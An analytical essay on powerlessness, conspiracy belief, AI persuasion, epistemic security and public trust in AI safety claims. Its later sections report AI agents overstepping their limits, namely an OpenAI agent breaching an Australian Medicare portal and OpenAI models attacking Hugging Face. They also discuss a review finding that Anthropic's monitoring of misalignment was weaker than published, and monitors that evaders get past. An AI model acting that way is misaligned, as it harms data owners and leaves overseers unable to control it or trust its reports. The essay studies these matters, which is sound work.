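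*Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* (Damen, Müller and colleagues, 2015) also measured attitudes. In the study, 120 Dutch students pressed buttons and listened for tones. For half, a matching tone usually followed at once. The others mostly heard random tones that came nearly eight seconds late or before they could press anything, and they felt much less responsible for the sounds. Some students then read the city's reasons for keeping its streets clean, while others wrote their own.

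Among students who read the city's reasons, those with a lowered sense of control cared more about cleanliness than the others (7.97 versus 7.24 out of 11, p = 0.055) and were more willing to join a campus clean-up (33% versus 10%). Students who wrote their own reasons showed the opposite pattern, with 20% of the low-control group volunteering versus 48% of the others.

This is the closest existing test of the claim that powerless people are easier to persuade, but it is weak. Each group had only about 30 students, and small samples also undermined the early experiments on control and conspiracy belief. Students who reported feeling less responsible for the tones were not reliably more persuaded by the city. There was also no neutral group, so feeling in control may have made some students more resistant, while lacking control had no effect. The arguments were sincere, so the study did not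 test manipulation.

Other research points the opposite way. *Power and Persuasion* (2017), a review, describes an experiment in which participants played either a boss or an employee and then read strong or weak arguments for a new mobile phone. The quality of the arguments mattered more to the employees than to the bosses. According to the review, feeling powerful makes people confident that they are already right, so they pay less attention. If so, powerless people should be harder to fool with poor arguments and easier to move with good ones. That might not protect them from AI, whose arguments can sound good even when the evidence is invented.

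Feeling less in control may also change which kind of influence works on people. *Locus of control* is a person's general belief about whether their own actions or outside forces decide what happens to them. Among 157 students in *Locus of Control and Social Influence Susceptibility* (1983), those who credited outside forces were more inclined to follow a group's norms but no more inclined to be swayed by information. In *Impact of Locus of Control on Health Message Effectiveness*, researchers prompted people to credit either outside forces or their own actions. Messages about society's responsibility for health worked better on the first group, and messages about individual responsibility worked better on the second.

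Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker (2015) likewise report in *Striving for group agency* that threats to personal control make people more attracted to groups that act together. A movement that offers company and a common purpose might therefore influence people who feel helpless more than a chatbot that lists facts would.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments tested whether feeling less in control makes people believe more falsehoods. Such a test would need six groups, one for each combination of three writing tasks and two kinds of conversation.

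Participants would first write about an event they could not control, an unthreatening situation whose outcome they don't know, or last night's dinner. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of losing control from that of uncertainty alone. For the first task, researchers should use the version that lowers people's general sense of control. They should ask participants how much control they feel only at the end, because asking earlier might restore their sense of control.

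Each participant would then discuss a factual question with an AI. The question should have a known answer that the participant is unsure of, with a belief between 25 and 75. In half the conversations, the AI would argue for the true answer with accurate evidence, and in the other half for the false answer with invented evidence. The questions should not be about conspiracies, because a general rise in suspicion could then look like successful persuasion.

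The main measure would be how many points people moved towards the AI's side. Helpless people would be easier to persuade if they moved further than others towards true and false answers alike, but easier to manipulate, which is the concern here, if they moved further only towards false ones. It would also help to know whether they act on their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which participants first commit to an action in principle and then commit money. Everyone who had talked to a deceptive AI would need a correction afterwards.

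The experiment should be able to detect a difference of about 3 points. In the first promoting experiment, individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so 3 points is 0.14 standard deviations. That equals the largest effect on conspiracy thinking expected from the writing exercise, based on the survey evidence. The experiment would need about 770 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

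It is harder to show that helplessness increases movement towards false answers by 3 points more than it increases movement towards true ones. This would take about 1,540 people per group, or roughly 9,200 in all. A study that large is feasible, since the British experiments on political persuasion had nearly 77,000 participants.

A null result would not rule out an effect from years of helplessness. To test for one, researchers could hold the same conversations with workers whose employer has announced that AI will replace them and with colleagues whose jobs are safe. They couldn't assign people to these groups at random, so they would have to recruit in at-risk occupations and test everyone before any announcement.

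## Epistemic security: from single beliefs to a whole society

A society can get worse at working out what is true even if helplessness and suspicion don't make anyone easier to fool. Seger and colleagues brought the term "epistemic security" into British policy debate with their 2020 report, published by the Alan Turing Institute. In a series of workshops, they developed plausible crisis scenarios and worked out what might stop a democracy from deciding and acting in time.

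They identified four weaknesses. Adversaries can interfere with public decisions more easily than in the past, and so can "blunderers", who do it by accident. Information is so abundant that essential messages may not reach the people who need them. Closed communities form quickly and reject anything that challenges their views. New technology makes it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. Conspiracy belief fits best under closed communities. All four weaknesses can exist without anybody feeling powerless.

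*Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) argued that epistemic security deserves priority among global catastrophic risks (GCR), even if the current situation isn't especially dire, because the level a society needs is rising. If Seger is right, a country could become less able to cope with crises while polls of conspiracy belief stay flat, as they have.

The idea has since come up in Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025) records a question about whether the government taskforce of that name had considered *Epistemic security 2029*, a Demos paper on Britain's "information supply chain". The minister replied that one of the taskforce's departments was working to build information resilience.

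Epistemic security has no standard measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, sensibly argues that counting AI-generated content is not enough, and that assessors should look at how that content affects a society's ability to coordinate and respond.

### From one conversation to a national average

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, start from the observation that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. To estimate the effect on a whole population, we can multiply three numbers:

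change in the national average = share of people reached × exposures per person × effect of each exposure

If 1% of adults each had one conversation like those in the first promoting experiment, which raised belief by 13.6 points, the national average would rise by 0.14 points (0.01 × 13.6). If half of all adults had the same conversation with a popular assistant, it would rise by 6.8 points.

| Case | Adults reached | Effect on each (points) | Change in national average (points) |
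|---|---|---|---|
| A few people talk to a persuasive chatbot | 1% | 13.6 | 0.14 |
| A popular assistant argues for the theory with every user | 50% | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Users discuss the subject with a slanted assistant | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| An assistant slips in arguments during ordinary use | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows use results from Velez and colleagues, converted to points by assuming that opinions have a standard deviation of 30. Their eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, or about 5 points, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

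The 1% figure is realistic for a chatbot that has to attract its own audience. Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

The figure of 6.8 points makes several assumptions, most of which push it too high:

- **Everyone is as easy to move as the participants**, who all started out unsure. The same evidence should move people who start near 5 by only about 3 points. If a fifth of users were unsure and the rest were near 5, the average user would move about 5 points, and the country about 2.6.
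- **Every user discusses the same theory.** In the experiments, people chose their own, and few users of an ordinary assistant would bring up any particular one.
- **The effect lasts.** In the large British experiments on politics, only about 40% of it remained after a month.
- **Nobody answers back.** News coverage, friends and rival assistants could all undo some of the change.
- **Each person has one conversation.** More conversations might add to the effect, but Velez and colleagues saw no build-up in their weekly surveys.

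The calculation also leaves out what people pass on to each other, which could make the total larger. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to improve or draft posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions in the posts in a consistent direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

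The researchers then modelled a social network in which an AI edits everything that people post. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the edited opinions they see. Suppose everyone starts at 50 out of 100, the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80, and people give their starting opinion a weight of 20%. In the first round, the AI moves posts from 50 to 53, and the average opinion rises to 52.4. The AI then edits posts that express these higher opinions, and the average eventually settles at 58.6, nearly three times as far from 50 as the first edited posts were. If people give their starting opinion a weight of 80%, the average settles at only 50.7. The size of the problem therefore depends mostly on how strongly people hold to their starting opinions, which we can't learn from a model.

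Tsirtsis and colleagues found some evidence of slant in a real product, a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to add context to posts. The context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts, and the researchers traced this to one of the guidelines X had given the model. They did not measure whether the feature changed anyone's mind.

### Harm without a persuasive conversation

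Convincing fakes can also make real evidence less useful to a society. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that guilty people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a minister takes bribes, and then a recording appears to show him taking one. If such a recording is 100 times as likely to exist if he is guilty, you should be 92% sure of his guilt. If convincing fakes are so common that the recording is only 5 times as likely to exist if he is guilty, you should be 36% sure. If the recording is real, the minister benefits from your doubt even though you have reasoned correctly.

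Experiments suggest that the liar's dividend is real but limited. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed politicians' responses to true scandals to more than 15,000 Americans. Falsely calling the story misinformation preserved more support than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, though that may change once people stop trusting video.

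The same doubt could weaken an honest warning about a flood or a chemical leak. *Exploring epistemic security*, in International Security Journal, treats people's responsiveness to good information as part of epistemic security, because producing and spreading that information is not enough.

AI also makes it easier to fake a crowd. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts and the replies to them, apparently so that the discussion would look spontaneous. This exploits the reasonable habit of trusting a claim more when several people seem to support it independently. If five accounts each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.7, someone who began at 50% should end up at 93% if the accounts are independent, but at most 63% if one operator runs them all. However, a fake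 crowd only works if real people see it, and evidence that one has changed many minds is hard to find.

False stories probably do the most damage in the first days after a crisis, when people must act before the facts are known. In 2024, after a knife attack on children in the English town of Southport, official information came slowly. Tech Policy Press describes how invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in its absence and fuelled riots against Muslims and migrants. In 2019, false WhatsApp rumours led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. The rumours were believable partly because the bank's share price had been falling.

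The Metro Bank rumour spread without AI. AI could make such rumours more frequent and more convincing, but the outcome also depends on how quickly somebody trustworthy provides the facts. The national average is a poor guide to the risk of a bank run, because a run needs only a small share of customers to act on the same afternoon.

### What influence campaigns have achieved

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence, describing a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they recruited local researchers, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and wrote much of the centre's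 material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. A few of these fakes drew enough attention that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted them.

The episode that spread furthest began in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had impersonated an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

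Much of this account comes from reports that the operators wrote for their superiors with ChatGPT's help. The operators had an incentive to exaggerate, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they did not cause.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI concluded that campaigns seemed to reach more people when they placed stories in established outlets than when they relied on fake accounts.

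This fits what Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) two years earlier. He said AI helps propagandists write more and translate better, but they still have to get the material in front of people in a credible way. But Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which would have been much harder a few years ago. So AI may be starting to help with distribution too, by getting fake authors past editors.

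OpenAI has also banned two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, for an influence operation aimed at American debates about AI. It found that another pro-Russian campaign was behind a website of copied academic work, but that campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences.

These cases are a biased sample. A company can only catch people who use its own models, and anyone can run a downloadable model without any company monitoring its use. The most effective campaigns may also have gone unnoticed.

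### The case that the fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. There was already far more misinformation online than most people wanted to read, so producing more would change little. Better fakes would also add little, because plain lies already worked on the minority who looked for them.

Later evidence has supported much of this. OpenAI thought the two campaigns it exposed in October closely resembled complex operations from before AI. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot moved opinions on immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher (0.349). Velez and colleagues estimate that their eight weeks of quiet persuasion would have changed 1% of votes in a basic income referendum, a result that could easily be due to chance, while one open conversation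 would have changed 21%. They add that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to put customers off.

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots could be cheaper than advertising, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter compared with $100. But they assumed that video advertisements work only 1% as well in real life as in a survey, the lowest guess among 12 experts, while chatbots keep their full effect. With the experts' median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, so the comparison gives campaigns little reason to switch to chatbots.

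However, the sceptics' argument is weaker for assistants that people already use, because nobody has to advertise them and users bring their own questions. Chen and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have produced larger effects in paid conversations. It seems reasonable to worry less about foreign operators flooding social media and more about a popular assistant giving slanted answers to users' questions.

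### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it changes | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful defaults in assistants | What the AI produces | Telling a model to be accurate cut its promotion of conspiracy theories by about two-thirds | Works only where the developer wants it |
| Advance warning | How people approach a message | Helps modestly in some studies, no clear effect in others | Can make people resist true messages |
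| Provenance labels | What people know about a file's origin | Labelling text as AI-written barely changes its effect | The origin doesn't show whether a claim is true |
| Fast correction | Belief after exposure | Dialogues cut belief in new conspiracy theories by about 7 points | Few people may seek it out |
| Real control over decisions | Powerlessness itself | Mostly correlations | Slow, and may not reduce conspiracy belief |

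Truthful defaults look like the best of these because they protect everyone who uses the assistant, including people who would never read a warning or look for a correction. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents be falsifiable as well as accurate. Falsifiability would help with misleading selections of true facts, which an instruction to be accurate does not fully prevent. Truthful defaults fail if the company itself wants the slant, so outsiders need to be able to test assistants, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with X.

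Fast corrections are hard to get to many people, but a simple fact list may do well. After the Trump and Kirk shootings, the list that Costello and colleagues tested lowered belief by only about 1 point more than an unrelated chat did, compared with about 7 points for the dialogue. To match the dialogue's overall effect, a government would have to get the list to roughly five to eight times as many people. That should be possible, given how few people accepted $1 to talk to a political chatbot, although the participants who read the list were also paid.

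Provenance technology is probably more useful for proving that something is real than for marking it as artificial. Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI and one that claimed to be human. But a digital signature showing that a recording came from a particular camera, or that a flood warning came from the weather service, would reduce the liar's dividend and make recordings strong evidence again.

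Warnings are the hardest to judge. A specific warning, such as a reminder after an attack that early claims about the attacker are often false, might do less harm than a general warning to be suspicious. It also requires very few resources.

These four defences would be worth having even if losing control did not make people conspiratorial. The fifth, giving people real control over decisions that affect them, depends on losing control having that effect if the aim is to reduce conspiracy belief. It is not among the seven priorities that Seger set out for Demos in 2026, which include local news, media literacy and crisis plans for online platforms. The closest proposal is a framework by Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin. According to CAMD's *Demos reports on framework for tackling*, they argue that democracy works only when people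 can see and trust its verification, deliberation and accountability.

There are good reasons, apart from reducing conspiracy beliefs, to give workers a say in how their employer uses AI, or patients a way to appeal against automated decisions. People may be entitled to it, and they often know things that the decision-makers don't. But a say that changes nothing could make people more suspicious. This may have happened in Macedonia, where opponents of the country's new name had become more suspicious a year after the referendum.

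## Public trust in claims about AI safety

The last step in the argument is that suspicious people will dismiss true claims about AI safety. These claims include warnings, for example that AI agents could escape human control, and assurances, for example that a company's monitoring would catch an agent that tried. People can believe the warnings and doubt the assurances, or the reverse.

Doubting a claim can also be reasonable, because people should put little trust in an unreliable source. Suppose a company wants to sell its new model, so it would call the model safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were not. The announcement is only 1.24 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not, so someone who thought the model was 50% likely to be safe should move to about 55%. If an outside evaluator would approve 90% of safe models and 15% of unsafe ones, its approval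 should move the same person from 50% to about 86%. Someone who mostly ignores the company and listens to the evaluator is therefore reasoning well.

### What the surveys asked

Recent American surveys of trust in AI measure different things. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers trust in what AI systems tell people. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, commissioned a survey about who should make decisions on AI, and Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) covers opinions of AI companies. CBS News (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) report what people think of the government and the political parties.

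| Survey | When and whom | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | November 2025, 1,090 adults | How much do you trust the information provided by AI? | A lot 5%, some 45%, not much 31%, not at all 19% |
| Anthropic | November–December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, AI companies 15% |
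| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026, 5,119 adults | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | Not too much or none 59% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, too much 8% |
| CBS News | May 2026, 2,064 adults | Will government policy make sure that AI is used appropriately? | Certainly or probably not, about two-thirds |
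| Navigator Research | July 2026, closely contested congressional districts | Is your opinion of AI companies favourable? | Favourable 23%, unfavourable 65% |
| Labow | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Which party would do a better job of handling AI? | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |

The table paraphrases most of the questions. Half of Americans trust what AI tells them at least to some extent. "Some" trust may be about right for a tool that is usually correct and occasionally makes things up. Among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 20% of people who never used it. Familiarity may build confidence, as NORC suggests, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to start using it.

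Familiarity doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The students who argued with an unreliable assistant stopped trusting it only when someone told them the right answers, and in the conspiracy experiments people's trust in AI rose even after an AI had misled them.

In Anthropic's survey, 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions, the lowest figure for any institution. Anthropic is itself an AI company and had no obvious reason to want that result. But the question was about power, not honesty, and people could believe what a company tells them and still want an outside check on its work. None of the questions in the table measured whether people believe a particular statement about safety.

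The wording of a poll also changes which group ranks first. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the tech industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, people preferred scientific bodies and government regulators, and the companies came fourth. Voters in the Fox News poll may have picked the industry because they thought it understood the technology best, even if they disliked the companies.

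A Navigator Research question shows how easily a survey can make distrust look conspiratorial. In closely contested districts, 65% chose a statement that AI bosses are "part of a corrupt elite" who profit from harmful, addictive products and use the money to manipulate politics, while 22% chose a more positive description. The first statement combines several accusations, so someone who only thinks that tech companies spend too much on lobbying may have chosen it as the closer of the two. Most lobbying is also public, and an accusation that doesn't involve secrecy isn't a conspiracy theory.

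Similarly, when CBS News asked about AI companies' motives for promoting AI, big majorities chose gaining power and replacing workers. Smaller majorities chose scientific progress and making everyday tasks simpler, so many of the same people must also have agreed with these kinder explanations.

### Trust in government follows the president

Trust in the government's handling of AI seems to depend a good deal on who is in power. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, under a Republican president, this was true of 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The national figure rose by only 5 points because the two parties moved in opposite directions.

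Confidence in companies shows the same pattern. The overall share with little or no confidence stayed at 59%, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Some of this change could be justified, since the new administration had different policies, but people who judged regulators only by their competence would probably not have split so neatly by party.

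People can want AI regulated even if they doubt that the present government will do it. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Opinions can also change quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Some of that may be chance. In Britain, three in five people were not fans of the AI giants, reports Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

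### Distrusting the companies but believing their warnings

Most Americans believe AI executives' warnings that AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). This suggests that distrust of AI companies does not make people dismiss everything the companies say. Eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to Labow.

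One reason may be that people are more easily persuaded by speakers who argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966), students read a convicted criminal's views on the courts. He persuaded few of them when he argued that the courts should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. An executive who admits that the company's product is dangerous may likewise be more readily believed, whereas one who calls it safe says what everybody expects.

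People may also have already feared AI and welcomed a warning that matched their views. Either way, distrust probably reduces belief in assurances more than belief in warnings. This is fairly good if AI systems are dangerous, but it would be a problem if a company had made a system safe and needed the public to believe it.

### Warnings as a plot, and assurances as a cover-up

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Two months earlier, OpenAI models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks. Two days after the essay, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that "There is a SICK conspiracy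 going on against AI and Data Centers", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that only China was happy about it.

The accusation is a conspiracy theory if it means that people secretly agreed to exaggerate the danger. But the posts ABC News quoted don't name any plotters or describe anything done in secret. Amodei and Altman made their case in public, and public agreement is not a conspiracy. Private messages in which they planned to frighten people with a danger they didn't believe in would support the accusation.

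Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to criticize their business sense, but his question is a good argument that they were sincere.

*Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, an Issues & Insights editorial reposted by Welborn (2026), makes a similar case. Drawing on public relations, it argues that stories become hot topics only because someone pushes them, so a sudden panic over AI "can't be organic". It also mentions that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave the same warning three years earlier, and that Stephen Hawking gave a similar one twelve years earlier. This counts against its theory, because the warnings were old and the attack on Hugging Face is an obvious reason why people suddenly paid attention to them.

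A more plausible version is that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. How much a warning counts as evidence depends on how often a company would give it without believing it. Suppose a company would give the warning 60% of the time if it believed it and 15% of the time if it didn't. Someone who was 50% confident that the company believed the warning should become 80% confident after hearing it. If the second figure is 45%, because warnings are good advertising, they should become only 57% confident. People can reasonably disagree about that figure without believing in a plot.

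The opposite theory is that assurances hide a danger. Companies have a motive to hide problems, so this suspicion is often sensible. In The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form*, Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories, accepts that AI companies may be withholding information or acting in their own interest. But he objects to the theory that they are developing AI to destroy jobs so that citizens depend on a basic income. He thinks suspicion becomes a problem when a person accepts no explanation except a secret plot and treats contrary evidence as further proof of it.

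Someone who believes that AI companies' warnings are advertising and their reassurances are lies can come to think that a company is equally likely to make any given statement whether or not AI is dangerous. Nothing the company says can then change this person's mind, but they might still be open to evidence from somebody else.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

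The government did go without this information for about three months. The conspiracy theory would be that OpenAI's managers knew in June and agreed to keep quiet to protect the company. That claim fits every part of the definition, and it could be true. The innocent alternative is that nobody at OpenAI noticed or understood what the agent had done until much later, which would reflect badly on its monitoring but not be a plot.

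The two explanations predict different things in the company's records. Logs and internal messages would show when an employee first saw the breach, who else heard about it and what they decided. If a regulator obtained these and found that staff discovered the breach in late August, people who believed in a cover-up should drop that belief. People who trusted the company should change their minds if the records showed that staff discussed the breach in June.

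When a company reports one breach late, people can reasonably suspect that there are other incidents they haven't heard about. But the late report doesn't justify concluding that the company invents all its safety results, because being slow to report a breach is very different from fabricating data.

### METR's review and the withheld examples

Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently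 ruling out misalignment".

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a member of the public who read the report carefully would have overestimated the monitoring.

This is the strongest of the three cases for suspicion, because Anthropic held back unflattering information on a matter of public interest. The theory is true only if Anthropic also had a harmful purpose, such as making itself look safer than it was. It may instead have removed the examples because they showed how to get past its monitoring, which would help attackers. Evaluators who have seen both versions could settle this by stating, for each omission, whether publishing it would have been dangerous. If most of the omissions were merely embarrassing, the suspicion would be right.

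People who believe in a cover-up would have to explain why Anthropic showed the examples to an outsider who then criticised it in public. But METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so its agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence than it would be from an evaluator with better tests.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government before the announcement. They judged that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

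The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat.

Companies and governments did coordinate in secret here on a matter of great public interest, but not for a harmful purpose. People who find a security flaw often keep the details private until others have had time to fix it, because publishing them would help criminals. So the secrecy in this case is weak evidence of a harmful purpose.

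People might suspect the companies of exaggerating the discovery to look impressive. The British agency's confirmation is evidence against this, though weaker because the US government had briefed the agency. The companies also brought their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just for show. People might also suspect that governments will exploit the weaknesses to spy on them before everybody has switched. The announcement can't rule that out, and a spy agency would presumably be tempted. But three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency told the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch, and a government that wanted to keep a weakness useful would be unlikely to let the companies announce it.

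Secrecy also did harm, because people who don't know which algorithms are weak have to guess. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), whose headline refers to a standard used in online finance.

The public could eventually check this claim completely, unlike those in the other two cases. Once enough systems have switched, the companies can publish their methods for any mathematician to test. If they never publish, or if the weaknesses turn out to be trivial, those who suspected hype will have been right.

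### How messages about AI risk affect people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, with 10,800 people, on the popular suspicion that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. So if companies are using talk of extinction as a distraction, it doesn't seem to work, at least with headlines. The experiments didn't measure trust in the people giving the warnings.

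The British experiment on AI in government comes closer to measuring trust. Trust in the government dropped sharply when the texts described a risk as well as the benefits, so telling people about a risk can damage trust in whoever is running the system. But the texts stated the risk as a fact, not as an admission by anyone.

No published experiment appears to have given people the same true warning or assurance about AI from a company, a government and an independent evaluator, then measured how many believed it. Such an experiment would be cheap, but it would also need a false version of each message to show whether people believe true messages more than false ones, as well as which source they trust most.

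### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Some evidence about AI safety has to stay secret, since it may describe how to attack something. People can still check many claims indirectly.

**Outside evaluators** can examine the evidence and report their conclusions. They need enough access, funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the company, and freedom to publish bad news. An evaluator that approves every model gives the public no information, however expert it is, so METR's criticism of Anthropic makes its partial agreement more informative. The public seems receptive, since independent experts were the most trusted group in Anthropic's survey, though only a minority (43%) trusted them.

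**Prompt disclosure** means publishing the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide" in 2025. Anyone can check the published instructions for a political slant, or give them to another copy of the model and see whether it behaves the same way. The instructions don't show what the model learned in training, and outsiders can't be sure that the company published the ones it uses.

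**Statements that could prove false** are useful because people without inside access can notice when they fail. The claim that "the risk was low" is hard to disprove, because a disaster might not happen even if the risk had been 10%. A company could instead promise that its monitoring will catch at least 95% of a certain type of attempt to evade it. If 12 out of 100 attempts by evaluators succeeded, the promise would almost certainly be false, since a monitor that caught 95% would let through 12 or more less than 1% of the time. Or the company could promise to notify the owner of any website its agents break into within a week of discovering the break-in. If OpenAI had made this promise, Australia would at least have had a rule for judging the delay.

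Companies can also keep a document secret and let people check later that it hasn't changed. To do this, they use a **hash function**, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the string, and it is practically impossible to make a second file with the same string. Anthropic and OpenAI could each publish the string for their cryptography paper now and the paper itself later, and everyone could confirm that the paper had not changed. They would need to choose a hash function that their own discovery doesn't affect.

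None of these methods will persuade someone who thinks the evaluators are part of a conspiracy. But each one makes the conspiracy harder to believe in, because it would have to include more people who would gain from exposing it.

### Does admitting failures lower trust?

The main objection to this openness is that it might backfire. If companies publish every failure, people will hear about failures constantly and may stop believing anything the companies say about safety. Politicians and competitors can also quote an honest report against the company that wrote it.

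The best relevant evidence is about vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

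If the same is true of AI, a company that admits failures would lose some customers but gain credibility. It might not be, because the health authorities were describing somebody else's product, while an AI company that reports a breach is admitting its own mistake. Some loss of trust would also be justified. People who had assumed that AI agents never break into government websites should trust a company less when they learn that its agent did.

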